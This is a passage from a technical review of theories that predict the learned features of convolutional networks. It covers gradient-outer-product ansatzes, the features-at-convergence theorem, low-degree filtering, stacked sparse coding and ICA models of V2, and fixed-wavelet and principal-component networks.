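The single-neuron theory explains how some filters become local, but only in the first layer and for artificial data. Other theories of supervised networks apply to real images and to every layer. Some relate a layer's trained weights to the predictor, the function from images to outputs that the trained network computes. Another, Neural Low-Degree Filtering, calculates each layer's features from the labelled images without training the network.

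The theories about finished weights concern the matrix WᵀW, where the rows of W are a layer's filters. In the first layer this matrix contains the energy profile. For K filters and a principal component u_i,

u_iᵀ WᵀW u_i = K e_i².

The matrix WᵀW also records how the filters combine different components, which the profile leaves out. But like the profile, it stays the same when a rotation mixes the filters, so a theory of it cannot predict the individual filters.

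### The average gradient outer product

Take a predictor f that turns an input x into a single number. Its gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each entry of x changes. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) over n training inputs is

AGOP = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

For a unit vector v, vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v. The leading eigenvectors of the AGOP are therefore the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive.

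For example, let the inputs be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and let f(x) = x₁² − 1. The gradient is 2x₁ in the first entry and zero in the others. Its average is zero because positive and negative values cancel, but the AGOP has 4 in its first diagonal entry and zeros everywhere else, which shows that f depends only on x₁.

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed that trained networks obey

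WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^s,

where the gradients are taken with respect to the layer's input and s is a positive power. They called this the Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is a guess at the form of an answer, which one then tests). Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended it to convolutional layers. Their version uses the gradient with respect to each patch that the filters read, adds up the outer products over all patches and images, and sets s = 1.

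Part of this proportionality follows from the chain rule. A patch affects the output only through the filters' responses to it, so every gradient has the form Wᵀb, where b lists how the output changes with each response. The AGOP is therefore WᵀBW, where B is the average of bbᵀ. If the later layers were equally sensitive to all combinations of responses, B would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the ansatz with s = 1 would hold for any filters. So with s = 1 the ansatz mostly describes how later layers use the filters' responses and by itself gives little information about which filters to expect.

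Beaglehole and colleagues compared the entries of the two matrices in publicly available AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models trained on ImageNet. The correlation was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG13, and in most layers of the other networks. It was lower before training, so the chain rule alone does not explain the agreement. The agreement also held in a smaller network trained on five other datasets. Larger patches lowered the correlation slightly, while max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood, raised it.

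The supporting proof shows only that the ansatz holds after one step of gradient descent from weights of exactly zero, under some conditions on the later layers. After that step, every filter is a multiple of the same vector, a label-weighted sum of patches, so both matrices have only one non-zero eigenvalue, with the same eigenvector. The proof therefore does not show whether the ansatz gives the right balance between several features.

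### Recursive Feature Machines

Any differentiable predictor has an AGOP, so the ansatz can also serve as a rule for learning features without a neural network. The Recursive Feature Machine algorithm applies it to kernel regression, which predicts the label of an input from its similarity to the training inputs:

f(x) = Σ_i α_i K_M(x, x_i).

Here K_M measures similarity, and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts. The algorithm has four steps:

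1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit the coefficients α_i to the training labels.
3. Calculate the AGOP of the fitted predictor.
4. Replace M with the AGOP, or a power of it, and return to step 2.

In the example of x₁² − 1, a good first fit gives an M that is large only for x₁. The next fit then measures similarity almost entirely by x₁.

Beaglehole and colleagues built a convolutional version that calculates the AGOP over patches. When they trained it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the leading eigenvectors of M looked like edge detectors. On CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, the eigenvectors often resembled Gabor functions at different orientations. The matrix learned from house numbers also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. The researchers took this as strong evidence that edge detectors come from the task and not from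 particular architectures.

The experiment shows that such features can be obtained without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a network. It is weaker evidence about the shapes of a network's filters. The SVHN patches were only 3 × 3 or 7 × 7 pixels, and in a patch that small, half a cycle of a wave is hard to tell from an edge detector, because both are light on one side and dark on the other. Eigenvectors are also always at right angles to one another, while a trained network's filters don't have to be.

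For deeper layers, Beaglehole and colleagues drew random filters from a Gaussian distribution with covariance M, applied them to the images, passed the results through a nonlinearity and ran the algorithm again on the outputs. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 81.4% with a fixed kernel to 85.0% with one layer of learned features and 87.3% with more than one layer. A convolutional network with three convolutional layers reached 84.5%. But the additional layers made no difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so these results are little evidence for the deeper features on photographs of objects.

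### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with an equation that they could prove. They assumed that training uses weight decay, a penalty of (γ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, added to the average loss. Let h_i be the input to a layer for training example i, and let δ_i be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output, Wh_i. If training has converged, the total gradient with respect to W is zero:

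γW + (1/n) Σ_i δ_i h_iᵀ = 0.

Now multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀδ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, written ∇_h ℓ_i. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/γn) Σ_i (∇_h ℓ_i) h_iᵀ.

Each example contributes its activations h_i, paired with the change in those activations that would reduce its loss fastest. An example that the network fits perfectly has no gradient, so it contributes nothing. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the small remaining errors balance its pull on the weights.

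This equation has no adjustable power and applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. But it holds at every point where the gradient vanishes, so it cannot be used to tell a good solution from a poor one. It also describes only the end of training. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST handwritten digits. At convergence, the theorem's matrix generally correlated with WᵀW more strongly than the AGOP did. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for the theorem's matrix was low for most of training and then rose sharply.

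The theorem also helps explain why the ansatz usually works. For kernels that depend on xᵀMx′, the AGOP and the theorem's matrix (multiplied by M) are sums of the same terms over pairs of training examples. They differ only in how they weight each pair, and both sets of weights measure how similar the two examples are. In a modular arithmetic task, the two sets of weights were nearly proportional. The two matrices worked about equally well inside the Recursive Feature Machine. Across 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 85.2% with the theorem's matrix, 85.1% with the AGOP and 83.7% with no learned features.

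### Where the ansatz and the theorem disagree

The correct power in the ansatz can depend on the depth of the network. If a linear network, f(x) = W_L···W₁x, has learned a target W*x, its AGOP is close to W*ᵀW* however many layers it has. Weight decay gives every layer the same singular values, the L-th roots of the target's, so W₁ᵀW₁ is close to (AGOP)^(1/L). If the AGOP is 16 times larger for one direction than for another, W₁ᵀW₁ differs between them by a factor of 4 in a two-layer network and by a factor of 2 in a four-layer one. The theorem needs no such adjustment, and in experiments with these networks, the cosine similarity between its matrix and W₁ᵀW₁ was at least 0.999.

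Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which the ansatz fails for every choice of power. The label is

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄,

and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). About one in 100,000 comes from a varied set instead. At the common input, the output changes only with x₁ and x₂, so these two dominate the AGOP. But the network still has to fit the rare inputs, and multiplying x₃ by x₄ at full strength takes much larger weights than multiplying x₁ by x₂ at a strength of 0.02. The layer's squared weights are therefore concentrated on x₃ and x₄. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the theorem's matrix and less than 0.068 for the AGOP.

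Such data are contrived, and the high correlations in AlexNet and VGG suggest that photographs do not cause such a severe failure. But the example shows that the AGOP, which measures how sensitive the output is to changes in typical inputs, can differ from the weights, which must be large enough to compute the whole function.

Neither equation lets one calculate a network's features before training it. The gradients depend on the layer's own weights and on all the later layers, so one needs the trained network to evaluate the gradients. One can use the equations to test whether proposed weights are consistent, and Recursive Feature Machines can search for consistent weights, but that search fits a new predictor in every round. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also derived a companion equation for WWᵀ, which does depend on the neurons' own axes, but this equation also requires the trained network.

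### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, proposed a method that calculates features directly from the labelled data. It starts with the input itself, z = x, and with labels y shifted so that their average is zero. It then builds each layer in three steps:

1. Calculate two averages over the training examples, the vector u = ⟨yz⟩ and the matrix C = ⟨yzzᵀ⟩.
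2. Keep the direction of u and the eigenvectors of C with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and project z onto these directions.
3. Feed the projections into a large number of nonlinear units with random weights. The outputs of these units become the new z.

After the last layer, a linear fit to z predicts the label. The method never trains the intermediate layers by gradient descent.

The vector u detects features whose value rises or falls with the label, and C detects features whose square rises or falls with it. In the earlier example, the label is y = x₁² − 1 and the inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The first entry of u is the average of x₁³ − x₁, which is zero, and its other entries are also zero, so no input correlates linearly with the label. The first diagonal entry of C is the average of x₁⁴ − x₁², which is 3 − 1 = 2. Every other diagonal entry is the average of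 (x₁² − 1)x_j², which is zero because x₁ and x_j are independent, and the off-diagonal entries are zero by symmetry. The only eigenvector of C with a non-zero eigenvalue therefore points along x₁. The random units then compute nonlinear functions of x₁, and with a suitable nonlinearity a linear fit can combine them into a good approximation of x₁².

The table compares this case with three others.

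| Label | u | C | Directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 on x₁ | zero | x₁ |
| x₁² − 1 | zero | 2 on x₁ | x₁ |
| x₁x₂ | zero | 1 between x₁ and x₂ | x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁³ − 3x₁ | zero | zero | none |

The label x₁x₂ shows why the method uses absolute eigenvalues. Its two directions, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, have eigenvalues 1 and −1, and both are needed because x₁x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]/4. With the cubic label, neither average contains any signal, even though x₁ determines the label. Dandi and colleagues note that transforming the labels first, or reusing the same data during training, can make some features like this detectable.

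Equal eigenvalues bring back the rotational ambiguity. If the label is x₁² + x₂² − 2, every direction in the plane spanned by x₁ and x₂ has eigenvalue 2, so the method determines the plane but not the axes within it.

### The connection with gradient descent

The averages u and C appear when one approximates the first steps of gradient descent. Consider a neuron with weights w, input z and nonlinearity σ. Let a be the effect of its output on the network's output, and let r be the remaining error, which is the label minus the network's output. With step size η, each step changes the weights by

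Δw = η ⟨ r a σ′(w · z) z ⟩.

If all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so r is close to y. The neuron's total input w · z is also close to zero, so σ′(w · z) ≈ σ′(0) + σ″(0)(w · z), and a is nearly the same for every example. Substituting these approximations gives

Δw ≈ ηa [ σ′(0)u + σ″(0)Cw ].

The first term moves all the neurons along u, in one direction or the other. The second term repeatedly multiplies the weights by C, so the part of w along each eigenvector of C grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. Since a is positive for some neurons and negative for others, the parts along eigenvectors with large negative eigenvalues grow as readily as those along eigenvectors with large positive ones.

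The formal theorem makes strong assumptions. Each layer's starting weights must be much smaller than those of the layer before, and the layers must be trained one at a time. The nonlinearity must be smooth, which excludes the usual one that sets negative responses to zero. The theorem also covers only a short period in which the weights stay near their starting size and the term containing C changes them by only a small fraction. It therefore shows only how the weights begin to move. Dandi and colleagues are extrapolating when they expect the leading eigenvectors to go on to dominate.

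A second argument applies even if the layers do not start at such different scales. The approximation leaves out terms in which the label depends on products of three or more activations. There are so many such products that a neuron with random weights has only a small overlap with any one combination of them. If the activations have m independent degrees of freedom, the typical squared overlap at degree k is about 1/m^k. On CIFAR-10, the measured overlap with the label fell as the degree increased. But this argument also concerns random weights, so it applies best at the start of training.

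Even within the approximation, individual neurons do not align with the eigenvectors, because each neuron starts with a different random mixture of eigenvectors and training strengthens the leading ones without separating them. The method imitates this with random units. "Rainbow networks" similarly model trained layers as random filters with a learned covariance, while some other methods use fixed wavelet filters. The theory therefore predicts a subspace for each layer and an order of importance within it, but it does not explain why single filters in AlexNet are clean stripes.

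### When a feature becomes learnable

With a limited number of examples, C contains chance correlations as well as real ones. A feature φ becomes learnable when its true correlation with the label, ρ = |⟨yφ²⟩|, is larger than the strongest chance correlation among all the features that the method might have chosen instead. Dandi and colleagues prove that, with n examples, the chance correlations are at most about

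r √( D(r)/n ), where D(r) = Σ_j v_j/(v_j + r).

Here v_j is the variance of the current representation along its j-th principal component, after removing the features already found. A component with variance far above r adds nearly 1 to D(r), and one far below r adds almost nothing, so D(r) roughly counts the components with variance above r. It is an effective number of dimensions. One chooses the r that makes the bound largest, up to the largest variance. The number of examples at which the feature should appear is then of the order of

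n ≈ r² D(r)/ρ².

For d Gaussian inputs with variance 1, r is 1 and D(r) is d/2, so the required number of examples is proportional to d. A feature with half the correlation needs four times as many examples. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it gives a scale rather than an exact count. It also requires ρ, and estimating ρ for real images takes a large sample.

This criterion implies that features should appear one after another as the dataset grows, each over a fairly narrow range of sizes. It also implies that keeping too many eigenvectors is harmful, because the weaker ones are mostly noise.

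For quadratic labels such as x₁² − 1, Dandi and colleagues compared their method with the first round of a Recursive Feature Machine. They proved that their method recovers the relevant directions accurately once n is much larger than d log d. With a kernel limited to quadratic functions, the AGOP remains almost entirely noise until n approaches d². If d is 1,000, d log d is about 7,000 examples and d² is one million. The kernel predictor has to estimate about d²/2 coefficients, and their errors add up.

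The AGOP compares better with Neural Low-Degree Filtering than it first appears to. To leading order, both methods start from the same estimated matrix of quadratic coefficients. Neural Low-Degree Filtering then keeps only the leading eigenvectors, while the result about the AGOP is based on its total strength over all directions. A Recursive Feature Machine that also discarded weak directions might need far fewer examples.

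### What further layers can find

In later layers, z consists of nonlinear functions of the input, so the same two averages can detect more complicated features. Dandi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with d Gaussian inputs. About √d hidden variables are quadratic functions of the inputs, and the label depends on a quadratic function of those hidden variables. The label therefore involves products of four inputs.

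With d inputs, a fixed kernel needs about d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. The layered method needs somewhat more than d^2.5 to find the hidden variables, which leaves a quadratic problem in √d dimensions. For 100 inputs, d⁴ is 100 million and d^2.5 is 100,000. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the prediction error fell and the hidden variables appeared close to the predicted scale.

Depth helps here because the label has a detectable quadratic relationship with each intermediate layer. Dandi and colleagues call this property low-degree compositionality. If the hidden variables had affected the label only through the cubic pattern in the table, they could have gone undetected even if they were just as useful for prediction. Whether the categories in photographs have low-degree compositionality is an empirical question.

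### Tests on CIFAR-10

The main tests on real images use CIFAR-10, with its ten categories merged into animals and vehicles. Dandi and colleagues present them as illustrations of the mechanism, not as evidence that the method can compete with ordinary training. In fully connected networks, Neural Low-Degree Filtering made fewer errors than either linear regression on the pixels or three layers of purely random features. It did best with an intermediate number of eigenvectors, and the best number stayed the same or increased with more training images, as the criterion for learnable features implies. A version that replaced the random units with their infinite-width average showed the same pattern, so the random units did not cause it.

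With few training images, the method matched or outperformed gradient descent. This was also true with more images if gradient descent ran for only a few steps. Given enough images and steps, gradient descent overtook the method, and it did so sooner when updating all layers together, as in ordinary training, than when training one layer at a time. This held for both fully connected and convolutional networks.

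**Alignment with trained networks.** The researchers compared the features directly, because two methods can reach similar error rates with different features. They trained networks with four hidden layers by gradient descent and took the eight leading directions of each layer's activations on 10,000 test images. They then measured how much these directions overlapped with the features their method had kept in the same layer (20, 40, 60 and 80 in layers one to four). They subtracted from each measurement the overlap that existed before training, and averaged the results over eight random starts.

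When the network was trained one layer at a time, each layer's overlap with its predicted features rose during that layer's training and then stayed roughly constant. These separate stages disappeared when all the layers trained together for 200 steps. This supports the theory as a description of early, layer-by-layer training, but is less informative about ordinary training, in which later layers can change what earlier ones learn. Overlap is also a lenient measure, since eight directions can fit inside a predicted 80-dimensional subspace without matching any single predicted feature.

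Dandi and colleagues tested the predicted sample sizes in a network with three layers. They calculated reference eigenvectors from all 60,000 images, then recalculated the eigenvectors from smaller random samples, 100 times for each size. The squared overlap between each eigenvector and its reference rose steeply near the predicted number of images, so the formula works reasonably well for photographs even though it was derived for idealised data. But the test only measures when the method's own eigenvectors become stable. It does not show that a network trained by gradient descent acquires the same features at those sample sizes.

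In a convolutional network, the averages run over locations as well as images. Applied to the pixels, the method gave a leading filter sensitive to colour, followed by filters for local contrast and edges. Several resembled finite-difference filters, which subtract neighbouring pixels from one another. The researchers obtained all of these filters by finding the eigenvectors of C.

The matrix C contains too little information for us to conclude that the theory has derived AlexNet's edge filters. With two categories, C is proportional to the difference between the average of zzᵀ for animals and the average for vehicles. In the first layer, z consists of pixel values, so C depends only on each category's average pixel values and pairwise correlations. As with whitening, Gaussian images without edges could therefore give the same filters. The filters may simply be waves that look like edge detectors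 in a small patch.

This limitation fits the theory's focus on early training, when ordinary image classifiers also learn mainly from means and covariances, as Refinetti and colleagues found. The method also depends on the labels, which is harder to reconcile with Chowers and Weiss's finding that random labels produce almost the same energy profile as true ones. With random labels, C contains only chance correlations. A useful test would be to calculate the filters from random labels as well and compare their energy profile with a trained network's.

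Higher-order structure can influence the features from the second layer on, because z then contains nonlinear functions of the pixels. Dandi and colleagues show the responses of the sixth-ranked feature at successive depths. At first it responds to edges and contrast almost anywhere in an image, and in later layers only to more specific spatial patterns. The researchers do not identify these patterns or match them to particular neurons in a trained network.

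## Encoding objectives applied to deeper layers

Whitening, principal component analysis and sparse coding need no labels, so one could apply them to every layer of a network in turn, encoding the output of the layer below. The deeper features would then depend only on the images, the architecture and the encoding objective. Neural Low-Degree Filtering also builds a network from the bottom up, but it uses the labels at every layer.

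### Why a second linear code adds nothing

Two linear layers that compute W₁x and then W₂W₁x can be replaced by a single layer with the matrix W₂W₁. Repeating an encoding objective doesn't help either. Whitened outputs already have the identity as their covariance matrix, so whitening them again can only rotate them. Principal component outputs are already uncorrelated, so a second principal component analysis finds the same axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) already makes its outputs as independent as a linear transformation can, so repeating it can't make them more independent.

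A nonlinearity between the layers helps because uncorrelated outputs can still depend on one another. Suppose that 10% of patches contain stripes with a particular orientation and spacing, and that the stripes are equally likely to have any phase. Two filters match the stripes, but one filter is shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Their outputs are

a = r cos φ and b = r sin φ,

where φ is the phase of the stripes and r is their strength, which is √20 when they are present and 0 otherwise. The outputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Rotating them only adds a constant to φ, so the statistics are the same at every angle, and neither whitening nor ICA can favour one.

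But both outputs are zero whenever the stripes are absent, so their squares have a correlation of 0.29. The sum a² + b² is 20 whenever the stripes are present, whatever their phase. No weighted sum of a and b has this property. A layer that receives squared outputs can therefore use relationships that a linear code does not capture.

### Complex cells and independent subspace analysis

The sum a² + b² is the standard model of a complex cell. Complex cells are neurons in V1 that respond to stripes of their preferred orientation and spacing wherever the stripes fall within a small region, whereas a simple cell's response depends on the exact position. Independent subspace analysis, a variant of ICA, learns this kind of pooling from images. It divides the filters into small groups and measures sparsity for each group as a whole. One version takes whitened patches, keeps the filters at right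 angles to one another and minimises the average of

Σ_g √( Σ_{i in g} (w_i · x)² ),

where g runs over the groups. Outputs of 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they are in the same group, but 7 if they are in different groups. Filters that tend to respond to the same patches therefore end up in the same group, even if their outputs are uncorrelated. As Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, note, learning with this kind of pooling leads to processing similar to that of complex cells.

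Rotating the filters within a group leaves the penalty unchanged, so independent subspace analysis determines a set of small subspaces but not the axes inside them. The choice of axes does not affect a complex cell's response.

### Predictions for the second visual area

Hyvärinen's group wanted to predict what neurons in V2, the cortical area after V1, respond to. They took 50,000 patches of 24 × 24 pixels from photographs of nature and passed them through 432 model complex cells, which covered 36 positions, four orientations and three frequency bands. They designed these cells by hand from Gabor filters and learned only the next stage, by running ordinary ICA on the cells' outputs.

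With a single frequency band, the learned features combined complex cells that lay along a straight line and shared its orientation. With all three bands, many features also combined different frequencies. Of the features learned from photographs, 59% pooled frequencies more strongly than 99% of the features learned from white noise did. In 86% of the photograph features, the most heavily weighted complex cell had the same position and orientation in every band, compared with 34% for white noise.

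A Gabor function covers too narrow a range of frequencies to match a sharp edge, so it has extra stripes on either side. An image reconstructed from one of the learned features had a sharp edge without these stripes. The researchers predicted that some cells in V2 would respond best to long, sharp edges without side stripes.

The available recordings gave this prediction little support. In area 18 of the cat, which is roughly comparable to V2, experimenters had found cells that seemed to pool complex cells within one frequency band, with no preference for complex cells arranged along a line. Hyvärinen and colleagues suspected that experimenters had not looked for cells that combine frequencies, because they were used to thinking of vision in terms of separate frequency channels.

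Later evidence about V2 mostly concerns texture. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* notes that V2 and V1 respond similarly to many artificial patterns. But neurons in macaque V2, unlike those in V1, prefer textures with the higher-order statistics of natural images to noise with the same spectrum. The model in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* reproduced this preference using weighted sums of V1 inputs, without a sparse objective. A stacked sparse model of V2 must therefore show this preference, but showing it would not establish that sparsity is needed.

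### Rectified units as sparse coding

These models of V2 were designed to explain the brain, but sparse coding is also mathematically related to artificial networks. Under certain conditions, the best sparse coefficients are exactly the outputs of a layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero.

Bowren (2021), in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, derives this for a dictionary whose elements φ_j have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The task is to find coefficients a_j ≥ 0 that minimise

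½ ‖x − Σ_j a_j φ_j‖² + λ Σ_j a_j.

Write b_j for the dot product φ_j · x. Because the elements are at right angles, expanding the square leaves no terms that mix different coefficients:

Σ_j [ ½a_j² − (b_j − λ)a_j ] + constant.

Each coefficient now has its own parabola, with its lowest point at b_j − λ. If that point is negative, the best permitted value is zero. The solution is therefore

a_j = max(b_j − λ, 0) = ReLU(φ_j · x − λ).

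This function is called the non-negative soft threshold. It is a ReLU unit whose filter is the dictionary element and whose bias, the constant added before the nonlinearity, is −λ. If each coefficient has its own penalty λ_j, each unit has its own bias.

Requiring coefficients to be non-negative doesn't, in principle, limit what a dictionary can represent, since it can include the negative of every element. Requiring the elements to be at right angles is much more restrictive. Suppose two elements have a dot product of 0.8, the patch is an exact copy of element 1, and λ is 0.3. The two ReLUs give 0.7 and 0.5. Sparse coding gives 0.7 and 0, because once element 1 is in use, adding element 2 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. A single ReLU layer leaves out this competition between overlapping elements, and including it requires further steps of inference.

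Bowren points out that the interpretation also fails for units with positive biases, because they would correspond to a negative sparsity penalty. A bias of zero corresponds to no penalty. Ordinary training does not keep a network's learned biases negative.

### Multilayer convolutional sparse coding

Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, extended this connection to deep convolutional networks. In their model, an image X is a sum of a few elements from a convolutional dictionary D₁, and the map of coefficients Γ₁ is itself a sum of a few elements from another dictionary, and so on:

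X = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, …, Γ_{K−1} = D_KΓ_K.

An element of D₂ is a small arrangement of elements of D₁, such as several edges that form a corner. All these equations are linear, so X = D₁D₂···D_KΓ_K, and a single dictionary could describe the same images. The model differs from a single dictionary because it requires sparse coefficients at every level, not only the last.

The simplest way to estimate the coefficients is to apply a soft threshold at each level in turn:

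Γ̂_i = ReLU(D_iᵀ Γ̂_{i−1} − β_i), starting from Γ̂₀ = X.

This is the forward pass of a convolutional network with filters from D_i and biases −β_i.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the coefficients are unique if, at each level, fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active coefficients can affect any one patch. Here μ is the largest absolute dot product between two different elements of a dictionary. More overlap between elements therefore lowers the limit, from five active coefficients when μ = 0.1 to one when μ = 0.5.

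This condition guarantees a unique set of coefficients, but the forward pass may not find it. The proof that simple thresholding identifies the right active coefficients uses a two-sided threshold instead of the usual ReLU, and its condition also depends on the range of coefficient sizes. If μ is 0.1 and the smallest active coefficient is half the size of the largest, the limit in the first layer drops from five to two, even without noise. Thresholding also introduces small errors in the coefficients' sizes, which tighten the condition in every later layer.

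**Trained weights.** The theorems apply to any dictionaries that meet their conditions, and the analysis takes a network's weights as given. A network with random filters and negative biases would carry out the same thresholding steps, with those filters as its dictionaries. The form of the forward pass therefore doesn't determine which features training will produce. It also doesn't establish that photographs are sparse sums of a particular network's filters.

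To connect their model with classifiers, Papyan and colleagues define a version that chooses the dictionaries for classification instead of reconstruction. When they estimate the coefficients by thresholding, learning the dictionaries becomes the same problem as ordinary network training, but the reconstruction objective no longer determines the features in this version.

Requiring dictionary elements to be orthogonal changes the learned features, even when the objective is reconstruction. Bowren trained an orthogonal dictionary on whitened 12 × 12 pixel patches. Some elements looked like Gabor functions, but others shifted phase halfway along or looked like high-frequency noise. The noisy elements disappeared with a smaller dictionary. Ordinary sparse coding on the same patches gave smoother, Gabor-like elements.

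### Spatial filters and channel mixing

A deeper convolutional layer combines information across neighbouring locations, as the first layer does, and across the feature maps, or channels, of the layer below. A layer with 256 input channels and 256 output channels has a separate 3 × 3 filter for every pair of input and output channels, which gives 589,824 weights.

Some architectures separate spatial filtering from channel mixing. A depthwise convolution applies one spatial filter to each channel, and then a 1 × 1 convolution mixes the channels at each location. In the same example, this takes 2,304 weights for the spatial filters and 65,536 for the channel mixing. If the spatial filters are simple enough to specify in advance, what remains to be predicted is mostly the channel mixing.

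In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) tested how much the spatial filters vary. They trained a VGG-11 on ImageNet, collected all the spatial filters in each layer and calculated the eigenvectors of their covariance. In every layer except the first, the leading eigenvectors were nearly the same, though they widened slightly with depth and sometimes changed order. The same patterns appeared with filters of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training on random labels distorted them slightly.

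These eigenvectors summarise a large population of filters, so they don't show that each filter has a standard shape. The agreement may also come largely from smoothness, since any collection of smooth patterns on a small square tends to have similar leading components.

Depthwise filters give more direct evidence about individual shapes. Zahra Babaiee and colleagues first grouped millions of these filters from trained networks and found only a few types, which resembled Gaussian blobs and their derivatives. They then reduced the set to eight filters in the network ConvNeXt V2 Tiny without a major loss of performance. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) later replaced these eight with mathematical formulas in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*. One filter is a blob and another sharpens the image. The other six measure how quickly the input changes from one side to the other, and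 four of those are off-centre. In a reduced version of the network, the formulas gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet as filters trained from scratch.

The formulas come from scale-space theory, which derives Gaussian filters and their derivatives from requirements on how a vision system should treat changes such as magnification. The theory had derived these filters only for the first layer, so the resemblance in later layers is an experimental result. Blurring also has a practical use in layers that reduce the resolution, because it removes detail too fine for the coarser grid, which would otherwise show up as false patterns. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reports that the depthwise filters of networks including MobileNets and EfficientNets usually look like Gaussians in these layers.

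### Networks with fixed wavelets

If simple spatial filters are enough, a network could use fixed ones. Scattering networks do this with wavelets, which are short, localised waves at several orientations or scales. The original version also fixed the channel mixing. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard et al., 2023) studies a version that learns it. Each layer applies one blurring filter and four oriented wavelets to every channel.

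This network reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with seven hidden layers, compared with 91% for ResNet-20, a standard network in which all filters are learned. Most comparable methods that also keep the channel mixing fixed reach less than 83% on the same dataset. On ImageNet, a version with ten hidden layers had the right category among its five highest-ranked predictions 89% of the time, the same as ResNet-18.

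Guth and Ménard likewise recovered most of a VGG network's performance by using their five leading eigenvectors and those eigenvectors' negatives as fixed filters. They placed the nonlinearity directly after the filters so that the channel mixing could not add the filters together to make new ones.

Good performance with fixed wavelets doesn't show that training would have produced wavelets, or even that the spatial filters matter much. As Guth and Ménard note, George Cazenavette and colleagues obtained similar performance from networks in which they trained the channel mixing but left the spatial filters at their random starting values. The close agreement between the filters that networks learn is better evidence for a derivation.

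### How far channel mixing is predictable

Channel mixing is harder to compare between networks because deeper layers, unlike first layers, don't all take the same pixels as input. Their input channels are defined by the layers below, which differ between networks. Guth's group therefore looks for the rotation A that best maps one network's activations φ(x) onto the other's, so that φ′(x) ≈ Aφ(x). If a neuron in the next layer of the first network has weights w, its counterpart in the second should have weights close to Aw.

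Guth and Ménard used this alignment to compare networks with the same fixed spatial filters. The leading directions of the channel weights were similar across different datasets, including two sets of 100 ImageNet categories with no category in common. The similarity extended well beyond the first few layers but gradually decreased with depth.

Labels affected channel mixing much more than they affected the spatial filters. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels had similar channel mixing up to the fifth layer. But the similarity between networks trained on random and true labels was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 is the highest that the number of neurons allows. In the first layer, Chowers and Weiss found almost the same energy profile with either kind of label. A theory that uses only the images would make the same prediction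 for both kinds of network, so it would be wrong about at least one of them in the deeper layers.

**Rainbow networks.** Guth and colleagues also propose a model of the channel weights. In the simplest version, each neuron's weights in a layer are sampled independently from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix C is the same for every trained network, after correcting for the rotation of the layer below. The layer's weight matrix is then W = GC^(1/2), where G has independent standard Gaussian entries.

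They tested this on scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10 by estimating C from several trained networks and drawing new weights at random. When the layers were wide enough, the new networks classified images about as accurately as the trained ones. The match was worse for narrow layers and harder datasets. Where the model holds, individual neurons have no special meaning, and the features are the leading eigenvectors of C. In one layer of width 128, about 30 of these directions carried nearly all the information needed for classification.

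Calculating C in advance would therefore predict much of what these networks learn. In a network with seven hidden layers, Guth and colleagues projected the weights of one layer at a time onto the leading principal components of its input activations. In the earlier layers, this preserved nearly as much of the weights' variance, and of the network's accuracy, as projecting onto the best possible directions. The method worked less well in deeper layers.

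This calculation used no labels directly, but the activations came from a trained network, and the labels had already shaped its lower layers. A derivation would have to start from the images and calculate each layer's components from the layers already calculated below it.

### A deep network built from principal components

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, built a network in this way, without labels or gradient descent. It has 11 layers and nine fixed spatial filters, of which eight are wavelets at different orientations and one blurs. They calculated each layer's channel mixing in four steps:

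1. Apply the nine filters to every channel from the layer below, and replace each wavelet response with its size, ignoring its phase.
2. Normalise the responses, then average each one over the whole image.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix of these averages across images.
4. Use the leading eigenvectors as the channel-mixing weights.

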